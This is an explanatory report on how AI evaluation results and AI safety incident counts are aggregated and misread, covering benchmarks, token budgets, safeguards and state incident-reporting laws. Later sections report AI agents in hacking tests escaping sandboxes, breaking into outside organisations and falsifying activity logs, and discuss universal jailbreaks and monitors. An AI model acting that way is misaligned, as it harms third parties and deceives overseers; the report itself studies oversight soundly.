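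| Estimate | Date | Test | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, trends report | December 2025 | Artificial Analysis index | 4 |
| AI Security Institute, trends report | December 2025 | METR time horizons | 8 (upper bound) |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| AISI | July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4 to 5 |
| AISI | July 2026 | Simulated network attack | Just under 7 for GLM-5.2 |
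| Mozilla, reported by Tom's Hardware | September 2026 | METR time horizons | 4.4 |
| Barry | October 2026 | Epoch's hacking index | 6 to 7 |

The estimates also differ on whether the gap is closing. AISI found that it had narrowed for hacking since 2025. Epoch AI found that the general gap had widened slightly, from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four months in early 2026. Both findings can be true, because they concern different abilities and Epoch's earlier figure is an average over almost three years.

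These numbers describe only the best open model, which few people can run on their own hardware. According to Tom's Hardware, Mozilla's report puts the best open model that fits on one server 10 points below the top score on the Artificial Analysis index, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip 23 points below. Those models may be the relevant ones for someone worried about what a small group could do in private. Epoch also warns that closed developers do not always release their strongest models, so the true frontier may be further ahead.

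### Two systems do not make a trend

The choice of examples can create a trend, as can the choice of measure. The trends report compares the safeguards of two leading systems released six months apart. The AI Security Institute's experts needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for one and more than seven hours for the other, or about 40 times as long. The report's summary gives this figure as evidence that safeguards are improving.

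Both times are for requests about biological misuse, which the institute describes as one of the most heavily defended areas. It found much less progress in other areas and in some other systems. Some very recent releases failed against basic, widely available methods, while others took specialists many hours to break. The institute says that progress "can seem rapid or very muted" depending on which systems and kinds of misuse people measure.

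An invented example shows how widely the summaries can differ. Suppose three older systems each held out for 10 minutes, and three newer ones held out for 10 minutes, 15 minutes and seven hours. Comparing an old system with the strongest new one gives a 42-fold improvement. The mean rises about 15-fold, from 10 minutes to 148, but the median rises only to 15 minutes and the shortest time stays at 10.

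Which of these to report depends on the question. The system with the strongest safeguards shows what a developer can achieve, and the institute's comparison is good evidence of that. But someone looking for harmful help can choose the system with the weakest safeguards among those capable enough to provide it, so the minimum matters more than the mean for the risk to the public. For capabilities, the maximum matters more, because a single highly capable system may be enough to create a new danger.

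Comparing these two systems also does not separate the effect of time from the effect of the developer. The institute found large differences between recent systems from different companies, and these two may have had different developers. If so, some of the 40-fold difference may already have existed between those developers' systems six months earlier. To show a trend, the institute would need to compare successive systems from the same developer, or all the systems it tested in each period.

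### What a fair summary would add

In the first example of this section, the evaluator published a mean that fell from 88 to 75. The evaluator could have prevented the misunderstanding by adding a short note, without naming any developer. The note would say that six developers took part, three of them for the first time, that the standard deviation was 15 points, and that the mean score of the three developers present in both years rose from 88 to 90.

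The standard deviation was under 2 points the year before, so readers can see from the jump to 15 that the group has split and that the mean may not describe any of its members. The real transparency index split similarly in 2025, when three companies averaged 78, seven averaged 36 and three averaged 15. Wan and colleagues report that developers of open models tend to be more transparent, and their figures imply an average of about 50 for the five open developers and 35 for the other eight. But IBM and AI21 Labs, which average 81, account for all of that lead. The other three open developers, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, average 30, less than the eight developers that aren't open. Printing the spread beside each group's mean would show this variation.

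Listing the systems is the best way to show what an average covers. If contracts rule that out, the evaluator can report the number of systems, the number of developers, and the largest number of systems from any one developer. Readers who see "nine models from four developers, six of them from one" can tell that the average could be 80 or 67.5, depending on whether each model or each developer counts equally. For a best-so-far line, it is useful to report the number of systems and versions tested at each stage, including those that never had the top score.

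A constant panel, a group whose members stay the same from one report to the next, removes the effect of newcomers and dropouts. To measure progress, the evaluator should follow the same developers and test each one's latest system. To check whether the test itself has changed, it should retest the same systems, since an unchanged model should score about the same. AISI instead holds the tasks constant. It has 96 short hacking tasks but uses only 70 of them to compare open and closed models, so that new results are comparable with old ones.

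But panels go out of date. Six companies appeared in all three editions of the transparency index. None of them is Chinese, so a report that followed only those six would leave out DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the best-known developers of open models. The evaluator should therefore publish the panel's result alongside the result for the whole group, and say how many developers are in each.

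## Which differences in testing must be adjusted for or stated?

Two evaluators can test the same systems and publish different averages because they ran the tests differently. An evaluator that kept the result of every attempt at every task can correct for some of these differences afterwards by recomputing all the scores for the same tasks and the same number of attempts. But it can't work out from old results what a system would have scored with another scaffold, a later version of the model or no safeguards. For those differences, it has to repeat the test or tell readers what differed.

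### Scaffold, token budget and attempts

The AI Security Institute measured the effect of a scaffold for its trends report. Its staff spent two weeks improving the instructions and tools they gave one leading model, without changing the model itself, and the success rate on hacking tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The new scaffold also needed only about 13% as many tokens to reach a 25% success rate. According to the report's main text, the institute measured the gain on its development tasks, but according to the chart's caption, it developed the scaffold on a separate set. If the main text is right, part of the gain may come from tuning the scaffold to the development tasks.

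The effect of a weaker scaffold varies, so an evaluator can't correct for it by adding 10 points to every result. On SWE-bench, a public test in which a model fixes real software bugs, the best outside scaffolds beat a minimal one by almost 40% in late 2024, but the gap was narrowing by the report's latest tests.

It is safer to test again. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that a February 2026 upgrade to the test's scaffold and token limits raised scores significantly. Epoch retested key models, gave the test a new version number and now shows only the new results by default. If it had added new systems' results to the old chart, readers would have mistaken the upgrade for progress in AI.

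Token budgets have an equally uneven effect. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models more tokens than published tests usually allow:

| Test | Usual budget, in tokens | Raised to | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench (software) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
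| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |

The last two gains varied widely between models, and the mathematics result comes from only 12 problems. The software gains are small partly because the usual budgets were already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which summarises this research, reports a gain of about 25% on software tasks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens.

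A fixed token budget lowers results most on long tasks. AISI found that the tokens a system needs grow roughly with the time a skilled person would take. An hour-long task takes millions of tokens and a week-long one takes billions, so a system with a low budget runs out on the longest tasks first. AISI's estimates of progress in hacking used a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. At that limit, the most capable systems could complete tasks of roughly 2 hours with 80% reliability. At 50 million tokens, they could complete tasks of about 14 hours with the same reliability.

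AISI deliberately chose a low token limit because without it the newest systems solve almost every task, and AISI can't calculate a time horizon. The limit also lets it compare new and old systems under the same conditions. But newer systems make better use of extra tokens, so the same limit holds them back more. For systems released over the past year, the fitted trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A difference of that size would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to 2.9 months. Identical conditions therefore don't guarantee a fair picture of change over time, so an evaluator who publishes a trend should show it at two or more token limits.

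Evaluators can adjust for different token limits without running every test twice if they record how many tokens a system had used when it first solved each task. One run with a high limit then also gives the system's score at every lower limit. Those lower-limit scores are only approximate when the system knows its budget, as it does in Epoch's tests, because it may work differently when it expects to run out.

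The rule for counting attempts can matter even more. A system that solves each task 40% of the time will solve 78% of them at least once in three attempts (1 − 0.6³), but a system that always solves the same 40% of tasks and never solves the rest will score 40%. An evaluator can't convert between average scores and any-success scores without the result of each attempt. AISI counted any success in three attempts for its hacking results in May 2024 but averaged ten attempts in most of the trends report, so readers shouldn't combine the two sets of results into one trend.

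Feedback between attempts also raises scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly. Scores rose by 25 points from the first submission to the best level reached when the models were told whether each answer was right, and by 9 points when they weren't. Both figures include correct answers that a model later replaced with wrong ones. Scoring only the first or last answer lowered results on most of the tests, but is probably closer to what an ordinary user would get.

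### Model version and safeguards

An evaluator should also say which checkpoint of a model it tested, because a later checkpoint can succeed where an earlier one failed. This happened with two checkpoints of Mythos Preview in AISI's simulated attacks, and McFadyen and colleagues state that their results for that model come from the newer one.

Results can differ even more when one test is run with safeguards and the other without. A test without safeguards measures what a system could do for someone who had got past them, while a test with safeguards measures what it does for someone who asks. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), an analysis from the research organisation FAR.AI, found that most companies reported only one of the two. OpenAI reported both for its o1 model. Anthropic reported results for "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 without defining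 the term, Google reported only results with safeguards for Gemini 1.5, and DeepSeek reported no safety tests for R1. Companies may have changed their practices since then.

Bowen and colleagues also tested four models. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they measured knowledge with chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger refusals. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make. GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70–75% of the mild questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. A report on knowledge alone would have made the two look equally risky. The models are now old, and the mild questions only approximate a test with safeguards off, but the example shows why evaluators need to measure both knowledge and compliance.

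Averaging results from tests with safeguards on and tests with safeguards off is worse than leaving one set out. Suppose two identical systems each complete 70% of harmful tasks with safeguards off and 10% with them on. If one developer reports the 70% and the other reports the 10%, the average is 40%, which describes neither system in either condition. No formula can correct this, because the gap between the two conditions differs from system to system. The evaluator should publish a separate average for each condition and state how many systems it covers.

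Results with safeguards on are more relevant to casual misuse, but results with safeguards off often better indicate what a skilled attacker could obtain. The AI Security Institute found that its universal jailbreaks drew out harmful information almost as accurate as that from a similarly capable model without safeguards.

### The 23 missing tasks

Evaluators sometimes leave out tasks that won't run properly on their computers. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) reported that GPT-5 scored 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks that human programmers had checked. A note explained that OpenAI had omitted 23 tasks because their solutions did not reliably pass on its infrastructure. The score therefore covers 477 tasks, of which GPT-5 solved about 357.

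GPT-5's score on all 500 tasks would be about 71.5% if it failed every omitted task and about 76.1% if it solved them all. The lower figure is only a bound, because a task that breaks on the evaluator's computer provides no evidence of the model's ability. A rival that scored 74% on all 500 tasks might be ahead of GPT-5 or behind it.

The real effect was probably smaller. Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks for similar reasons, which could change a score by at most 3.2 points. When Epoch removed those tasks from another published result for GPT-5 Mini, the score fell only from 59.9% to 59.8%. At least one model had already solved 11 of the 16, so they were not unusually hard. But OpenAI's 23 tasks are a different set, and the only way to be sure is to compare systems on the tasks they all attempted, which is possible because OpenAI listed the 23.

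According to the same note, GPT-5 received a short prompt telling it to check its solutions thoroughly, which did not help the older o3 model. Whether such help is unfair depends on the aim of the comparison. If every system gets the same prompt and scaffold, differences in either cannot explain the gap in scores, but the shared choice may favour some systems. Tailoring them to each system brings the scores closer to what a determined user could achieve, but the scores then also depend on how hard the evaluator worked on each one.

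Restricting a comparison to shared tasks does not correct for flawed or memorized tasks, which turned out to be a bigger problem in SWE-bench Verified than the tasks OpenAI had omitted. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least 59.4% of them (about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole set) had serious flaws, such as tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that every leading model it examined could reproduce some of the original problems or solutions from memory, and it stopped reporting scores on the test.

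### When the mix of tasks reverses a result

Two groups of systems may attempt different proportions of easy and hard tasks. In the following invented example, group B does better on both kinds of task, yet group A has the higher overall pass rate:

| Group | Easy tasks passed | Hard tasks passed | Mix of easy and hard | Overall | On an equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 30% | 80/20 | 78% | 60% |
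| B | 95% | 40% | 20/80 | 51% | 67.5% |

Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Group A leads by 27 points only because most of its tasks were easy. This can happen in an aggregate report if, for example, an evaluator gives its hardest tasks only to the most capable systems.

The remedy is direct standardisation, which applies each group's pass rates to one shared mix of tasks:

adjusted score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

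Here p is the group's pass rate in each task category, w is that category's share of the shared mix, and the shares add up to 1. With equal shares, group A scores 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60%, and group B scores 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 40% = 67.5%.

Group B would lead on any mix, by 5 to 10 points, because it is better in both categories. In other cases, the leader depends on the mix. If one group passes 95% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones, and another passes 85% and 45%, the first leads only when easy tasks make up more than 60% of the mix. In such cases, the evaluator should choose the mix before seeing the results, explain the choice and publish the pass rates for each category so that readers can apply their own mix.

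An adjusted score can also be less certain than the raw one. If group A attempted 100 tasks, the 20 hard ones determine half of its adjusted score, and the standard error rises from 4.1 points for the raw score to 5.4 for the adjusted one. With 100 tasks for each group, the 95% interval for B's adjusted lead of 7.5 points runs from about −5 to 20. The adjustment has removed A's false lead, but showing clearly that B is ahead would take roughly 1,000 tasks per group.

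### Combining results from different tests

Direct standardisation works only if every group attempted every category of task. Item response models, which testing organisations use to compare candidates who sat different exams, can manage with less overlap. They estimate the ability of each system and the difficulty of each test together. A common version uses this curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

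The parameter a controls how sharply the test separates strong systems from weak ones. A system whose ability equals the test's difficulty has an expected score of 50%.

Suppose a is 1 and system X scores 73% on an easy test, while system Y scores 50% on a hard one. A third system took both tests and scored 50% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one. According to the formula, the hard test is therefore 1 unit more difficult than the easy one, and X and Y have the same ability even though their scores differ by 23 percentage points.

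Epoch AI uses this kind of model for its Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch and Google DeepMind, describes the method. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capabilities, the index fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places every other model relative to them. A model at 140 is halfway between the two, but the scale has no natural zero, so the model can't be called "7% less capable" than GPT-5.

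The method assumes that one number can describe a system's ability on every test. Epoch's index covers coding, mathematics, agentic work, knowledge and writing, so a system that is excellent at mathematics and poor at writing may get a high or low score depending on which tests it took. Comparisons between tests can also be wrong if a developer trained its model on the questions in one test. The model's high score then makes that test look easier than it is, which affects the estimates for other systems. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* offers some reassurance, since its estimates of ability rise steadily over time even though the calculation doesn't use release dates. An evaluator can also repeat an analysis with a different index. When *Frontier Lag* did so, two of its findings kept the same direction, although the alternative index covered only 55% of the papers.

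Tests that are too easy cause another failure. AISI estimates time horizons with a similar curve, measuring difficulty by the time a human expert needs. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time and GPT-5.5 solved five every time, even with the low token limit. These results show that both systems are very capable, but they put almost no upper limit on either system's time horizon.

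Hierarchical models help with another problem: evaluators often have plenty of data for some tests and very little for others. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents the UK institute's software for building such models. The models group questions into topics and topics into broader fields. They assume that results in related groups resemble each other, so a low score on one reasoning test slightly lowers the estimate for another. They produce an estimate for each level, with a range of plausible values.

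In one example from Luettgau and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got about 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions right but only 47% of 1,257 coding questions. Pooling all the questions gives about 78%, because most of them are about reasoning. The hierarchical model instead put overall performance midway between the two fields. A simple average of the two percentages gives nearly the same result, although they argue that it doesn't give a reliable standard error. The midpoint reflects a choice to treat the two fields as equally important, and the 47% is more relevant to someone who wants help only with coding.

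Borrowing information across groups can hide a system that really is different. Suppose a group of systems averages 50%, and their true scores have a standard deviation of 5 points. A new system scores 80% on a small test with a standard error of 10 points. A simple hierarchical model gives the new result a weight of 5² / (5² + 10²), or 0.2, and estimates the true score at 56%. That estimate is sensible if the 80% was mostly luck, but if the system really is that much better, the evaluator will miss it until more data arrive. With a standard error of 2 points, the estimate would be about 76%. An evaluator looking for dangerous outliers should therefore report the raw score next to the modelled one.

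The user also has to specify in advance which results are plausible and check that the calculation has settled on a stable answer. Luettgau and colleagues recommend simulating results from the starting assumptions to see whether they look reasonable. They treat two systems as equivalent when the narrower range lies entirely inside the wider one. This rule is risky because a system tested on very few tasks has a wide range, so it could count as equivalent to almost any other system.

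There is some evidence that hierarchical models are worth the effort. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares four ways of calculating uncertainty and finds that methods that ignore the grouping of tasks can produce false differences between models. On a test of AI agents, the hierarchical model's estimates of the effect of extra reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from resampling whole groups of tasks, the best-known alternative that accounts for the grouping. This stability doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, because a model with strong starting assumptions will be stable even when those assumptions are wrong.

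### What an error bar leaves out

The error bars in the trends report show how much a score might change with a different sample of similar tasks. The formula behind them treats every task as independent, but tasks often come in families. Suppose a test has 100 tasks in 10 families of 10, and results within a family have a correlation of 0.3. The true standard error is then about 1.9 times what the formula gives (√(1 + 9 × 0.3)), so a 95% interval of ±8 points would become about ±15. For its later hacking estimates, AISI repeatedly resampled both tasks and attempts.

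Error bars over tasks also ignore mistakes in marking. Evaluators often use an AI model to mark open-ended answers, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) warns against running statistics directly on its raw scores. If the marker accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of right ones, a system that is right 40% of the time will score 44%, and one that is right 80% of the time will score 78%. The gap shrinks from 40 points to 34, and adding more questions would narrow the error bars without correcting the scores. If people mark a sample of the answers, the evaluator can estimate both error rates and correct the scores. The evaluator can also replace the marker, as OpenAI did for one test in the GPT-5 launch after finding that the default marker, GPT-4o, often misjudged answers.

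The error bars don't account for differences in the scaffold, token limit or checkpoint, or for leaked questions, either. A narrow bar means the evaluator measured performance precisely under one set of conditions. An average across several sets of conditions can have a narrow error bar even when the results it combines aren't comparable.

### The limits of adjustment

Statistical adjustment can correct only for differences that someone has recorded. In school league tables, for example, officials can adjust exam results for pupils' earlier grades, but not for private tutoring if nobody has collected data on it. In the example of groups A and B, tasks within the "easy" and "hard" categories may also differ in ways that nobody recorded. If A's hard tasks came from a newer and tougher set than B's, A's 30% might be the better result. B's adjusted lead would then be wrong, and readers could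 not tell from the published numbers.

Evaluators can also adjust for too much. If a school improves its results by persuading pupils to attend more often, adjusting for attendance removes part of what the school achieved. In AI testing, the evaluator sets the token limit, so it makes sense to equalise it. But the number of tokens a system uses depends partly on the system, and adjusting for it removes some of the progress that comes from newer systems using extra tokens well. Similarly, dropping every task that a system refused removes the effect of its safeguards, which may be what the reader wants to know.

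Even a perfect adjustment doesn't make rankings reliable. Suppose ten systems have true scores of 50, 51 and so on up to 59, and the evaluator measures each with an independent standard error of 3 points. Two systems with adjacent true scores will come out in the wrong order 41% of the time, and the best system's average rank will be between second and third. The evaluator can report with confidence that the system at 59 is better than the one at 50, but not which system ranks fourth. An aggregate report that sorts unnamed systems into bands, such as "top third", is also unreliable for systems near the boundaries between bands.

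### Recording the conditions

Readers can judge these differences only if evaluators record them, and most published results lack the necessary details. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes one attempted fix, a shared format and public database called Every Eval Ever. Each record includes who produced the result and how, which model they tested, which settings they used and how to read the score. Contributors can leave fields blank, and if two records conflict, the database keeps both. It holds about 230,000 results.

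Supposedly identical tests can produce scores that differ by as much as 20 percentage points. In one case, researchers traced conflicting scores for the same Llama model on a well-known knowledge test to differences in the software used to run and mark it. When the Every Eval Ever team repeated some tests from an established leaderboard, its results mostly matched the official ones, and procedural errors explained the exceptions. So evaluators can often reproduce a score when the procedure for obtaining it is documented.

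*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a reporting tool built on this database. For each result, a card shows whether the record includes the settings needed to repeat the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score and whether other reports disagree. It also breaks a headline score into its parts, so readers can trace a claim about mathematical ability, for example, to a specific set of problems and a scoring rule. Researchers can see every missing setting, and policymakers can read a plain-language summary.

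The tool covers about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. Among 50,461 combinations of model, test and scoring rule, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. The limit on output length was missing from 95.6%, and the temperature, which controls how random the output is, was missing from 93.9%. For tests of AI agents, every record lacked the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. Some of these details may exist in documents that the database did not capture, so the share with settings that evaluators never published is probably lower than 96.5%.

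Developers' own results were the least complete. For 180 pairs of model and test reported by both the developer and an outsider, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' contained 16.6% on average. Such overlap is rare, since 98.2% of all pairs had results from only one party. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold. Some of those differences may be due to chance, because the threshold does not account for the number of questions in each test.

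An evaluator that withholds names can still publish most of this information for a group as a whole. The table lists what the evaluator needs to correct each difference, and what to state if it can't.

| Condition | Needed for a correction | To state otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Task subset | Result for each task | Number omitted, the reason, and the highest and lowest possible scores |
| Task mix | Pass rate in each category | Share of each category in each group |
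| Attempts | Result of each attempt | Number allowed, scoring rule and any feedback |
| Token budget | Tokens used when each task was first solved | Limit, and whether scores were still rising when systems reached it |
| Scaffold | A new test | Whether all systems shared one scaffold, and when it changed |
| Model version | A new test | Number of results from later checkpoints |
| Safeguards | A new test | Separate results, with the number of systems in each |

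## What can a count of AI safety incidents show?

A count of AI safety incidents usually has no denominator, unlike a test score, where the evaluator knows how many tasks it set. The count shows how many events people noticed, classed as incidents and reported. That number depends on how often the systems misbehaved, but also on how much they ran and how closely people watched them. Two American states will soon compile such counts without naming the companies, and neither state's law requires a denominator.

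### The yearly reports in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", meaning those that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report any "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents through a confidential portal on the office's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* web page.

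From 1 January 2027, the office must send the Legislature and the Governor a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed. The office must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security, according to the text of the law reproduced by the legal research site Counsel Stack. The original incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders can't use them to check the totals.

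The law sets no minimum number of developers behind a published figure and lets the office decide how to group and sort incidents. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, treats how incident information is sorted as one of the early design choices that will shape how California manages risk for years. No yearly report exists yet. The entry in the state's register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, gives 1 January 2027 as the first due date and lists no filing.

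New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on the same day. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state has already opened its portal, run by a new office within the Department of Financial Services. IRMI, a risk and insurance publisher, describes the Act's reporting rules, which differ from California's in several ways.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
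|---|---|---|
| Developer's deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has reason to believe, that an incident occurred |
| First yearly report | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Recipients | Legislature and Governor | Governor, legislative leaders and senior members of two technology committees |
| Other required contents | None | Anything the office considers relevant to frontier model safety, and any proposed changes to the law |
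| Developers that follow an approved federal rule instead | No duty to send copies to the state | Must send the state copies |

The provision in the last row could distort California's count. The office may accept a federal reporting rule as equivalent even if that rule sends nothing to California. If a developer switched to the federal rule, its incidents could then disappear from the state's total, and the total would fall even if safety had not changed.

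California also counts incidents by the date of review. If a developer reports an incident in December 2026 and the office reviews it in February 2027, the incident belongs in the January 2028 report. The office must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review those from the public, so a year could look more dangerous because staff reviewed more public reports.

### What qualifies as an incident

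California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes true. The law defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
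- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.

An earlier draft of SB 53 would have produced a higher count. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July 2025 analysis, *SB 53*, describes a version that counted theft of model weights even if nobody was hurt, loss of control if it damaged property, and deception without proof that it increased catastrophic risk. The committee proposed the yearly anonymous summary in the same analysis.

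The first big test of the final wording came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that AI agents in one of its internal hacking tests had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, a state official told a hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. If the first yearly report shows zero incidents, readers won't know whether developers had none, had only incidents below the threshold, or failed to report.

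KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* attributes the official's answer to the law's exclusion of safety evaluations and its focus on death, injury and catastrophic harm. But the exclusion applies only to the fourth kind of incident, and only when the evaluation was designed to elicit deception. OpenAI was measuring hacking ability, and investigators found that the agents had falsified parts of their activity logs. A stricter official might have decided that the falsification met the fourth definition, if it also showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. California's count would then be one higher for the same event.

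People who agree on what an incident is can still disagree about the unit to count, and counts in different units can't be meaningfully added together. The Hugging Face breach was one incident, but about 700 agents joined the attack, according to Mission Local, and Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 automated actions. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in an international incident monitor, treats intrusions by Claude models at three organisations as one event. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the AI Security Institute documented 19 "actions" by two models.

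### How much the systems ran, and who was looking

Four things determine the expected size of a count:

expected count = runs × event rate × share detected × share reported

A count of events describes how systems behave only when it is divided by the number of runs. Suppose one developer flags 200 events in 1,000,000 runs and another flags 20 in 10,000. The first has ten times as many events, but its rate is 0.02%, a tenth of the second's 0.2%. Chance is very unlikely to explain the difference, because the 95% interval for the second rate is about 0.12% to 0.31%, well above 0.02%. Combining the two developers gives 220 events in 1,010,000 runs, or 0.022%, which is close to the first developer's rate and hides the second's. An aggregate report therefore needs the range of rates as well as the combined rate, if it can include the range without exposing any developer.

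Detection can affect an incident count as much as use does. Suppose two developers each have 1,000 serious events. One checks every run with a monitor that catches 80% of them, and finds 800. The other uses the same monitor on only 5% of its runs, and finds about 40. A reader who saw only the counts would favor the second developer, even though it was less careful. The same problem affects trends. If an industry halved its event rate but tripled the share of events it detected, its count would rise by 50%.

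Anthropic's count of three intrusions depended on a review of more than 140,000 hacking evaluation runs, which the company carried out after OpenAI's disclosure, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says AI models accessed systems of 3 real organizations during testing*. Before that review, the known total was zero. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reports that two of the three organisations told Anthropic they had not noticed the activity, so victims' reports alone would not have given a reliable count.

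A count also includes only incidents from the period searched. OpenAI restricted the outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. Reuters later connected OpenAI's agents to the May hijacking of a German website.

A monitor can also raise the count by flagging harmless runs. Suppose 200 real events occur in 1,000,000 runs, and a monitor catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of the other runs. It will flag 180 real events and about 1,000 harmless runs, so roughly 85% of its flags will be false. An evaluator should therefore say whether people have checked the events in its count.

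Developers also differ in what they can report and how willing they are to report it. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, point out that the developer of an open model often can't see what happens when other people run it. They also argue that the RAISE Act gives some actors a reason to avoid reporting. In July, KQED noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that models had escaped their test environments, and that other developers' silence did not mean they had no such incidents. By September, Meta had disclosed such incidents too.

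Voluntary disclosure also takes time. *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a process announced in September 2026, under which OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases that involve other organisations take longer, so a count of recent disclosures will tend to miss some of the most serious events. The earliest of the six incidents dated from October 2025, and one covered two occasions three months apart.

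### Small counts are very uncertain

The number of serious incidents in a year may be so small that chance dominates it. Statisticians usually model rare, independent events with the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of seeing k events when the expected number is λ:

P(k) = e^(−λ) λᵏ / k!

Suppose an office counts three incidents. The 95% interval for the expected number runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, so its upper end is more than 14 times its lower end. If the expected number were 0.6, the office would count three or more incidents only about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 8.8, the office would count three or fewer about as often.

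| Incidents counted | Compatible expected number |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 |
| 30 | 20 to 43 |
| 300 | 267 to 336 |

A first report with no incidents would be compatible with an underlying rate of more than three a year. If incidents rose from three one year to six the next, newspapers could correctly write that they had doubled, but nine incidents would split at least that unevenly between two years about half the time even if the underlying rate stayed the same. After a year with three incidents, there would have to be about 12 the following year before chance became an unlikely explanation.

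Anthropic's three intrusions in 140,000 runs come to about 2 per 100,000, with an interval from 0.4 to 6.3. This interval is probably too narrow because the intrusions were not independent. All three happened in tests that one configuration error had connected to the open internet. The denominator is also doubtful, since a run with no connection could not have produced an intrusion. If only a tenth of the runs were connected, the rate among those runs would be ten times higher.

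### Tens of thousands of episodes

In late September 2026, Mills (2026) reported a much larger number in *Scoop*, an article for the news site Axios. Citing unnamed sources, Mills wrote that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. According to Mills, the sheer number showed a problem "orders of magnitude more complex" than the public knew.

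The total includes incidents from both internal tests and the real world. In some of the tests, the companies were trying to make the models misbehave. The total also counts failed attempts to get past safeguards as well as successful ones. Most of the incidents were not known to have caused harm outside the companies.

Mills also explains that a large count need not mean a high rate, because developers carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs, or more. But the published figures are too vague to calculate a rate. They could describe 10,000 episodes in 900,000 runs, which is about 1%, or 50,000 in 200,000, which is 25%. Some episodes also occurred outside tests, and the number of test runs can't be used to calculate a rate for those. The total does show that the companies had far more episodes to examine than they had made public, and that they need a way to find the serious ones quickly.

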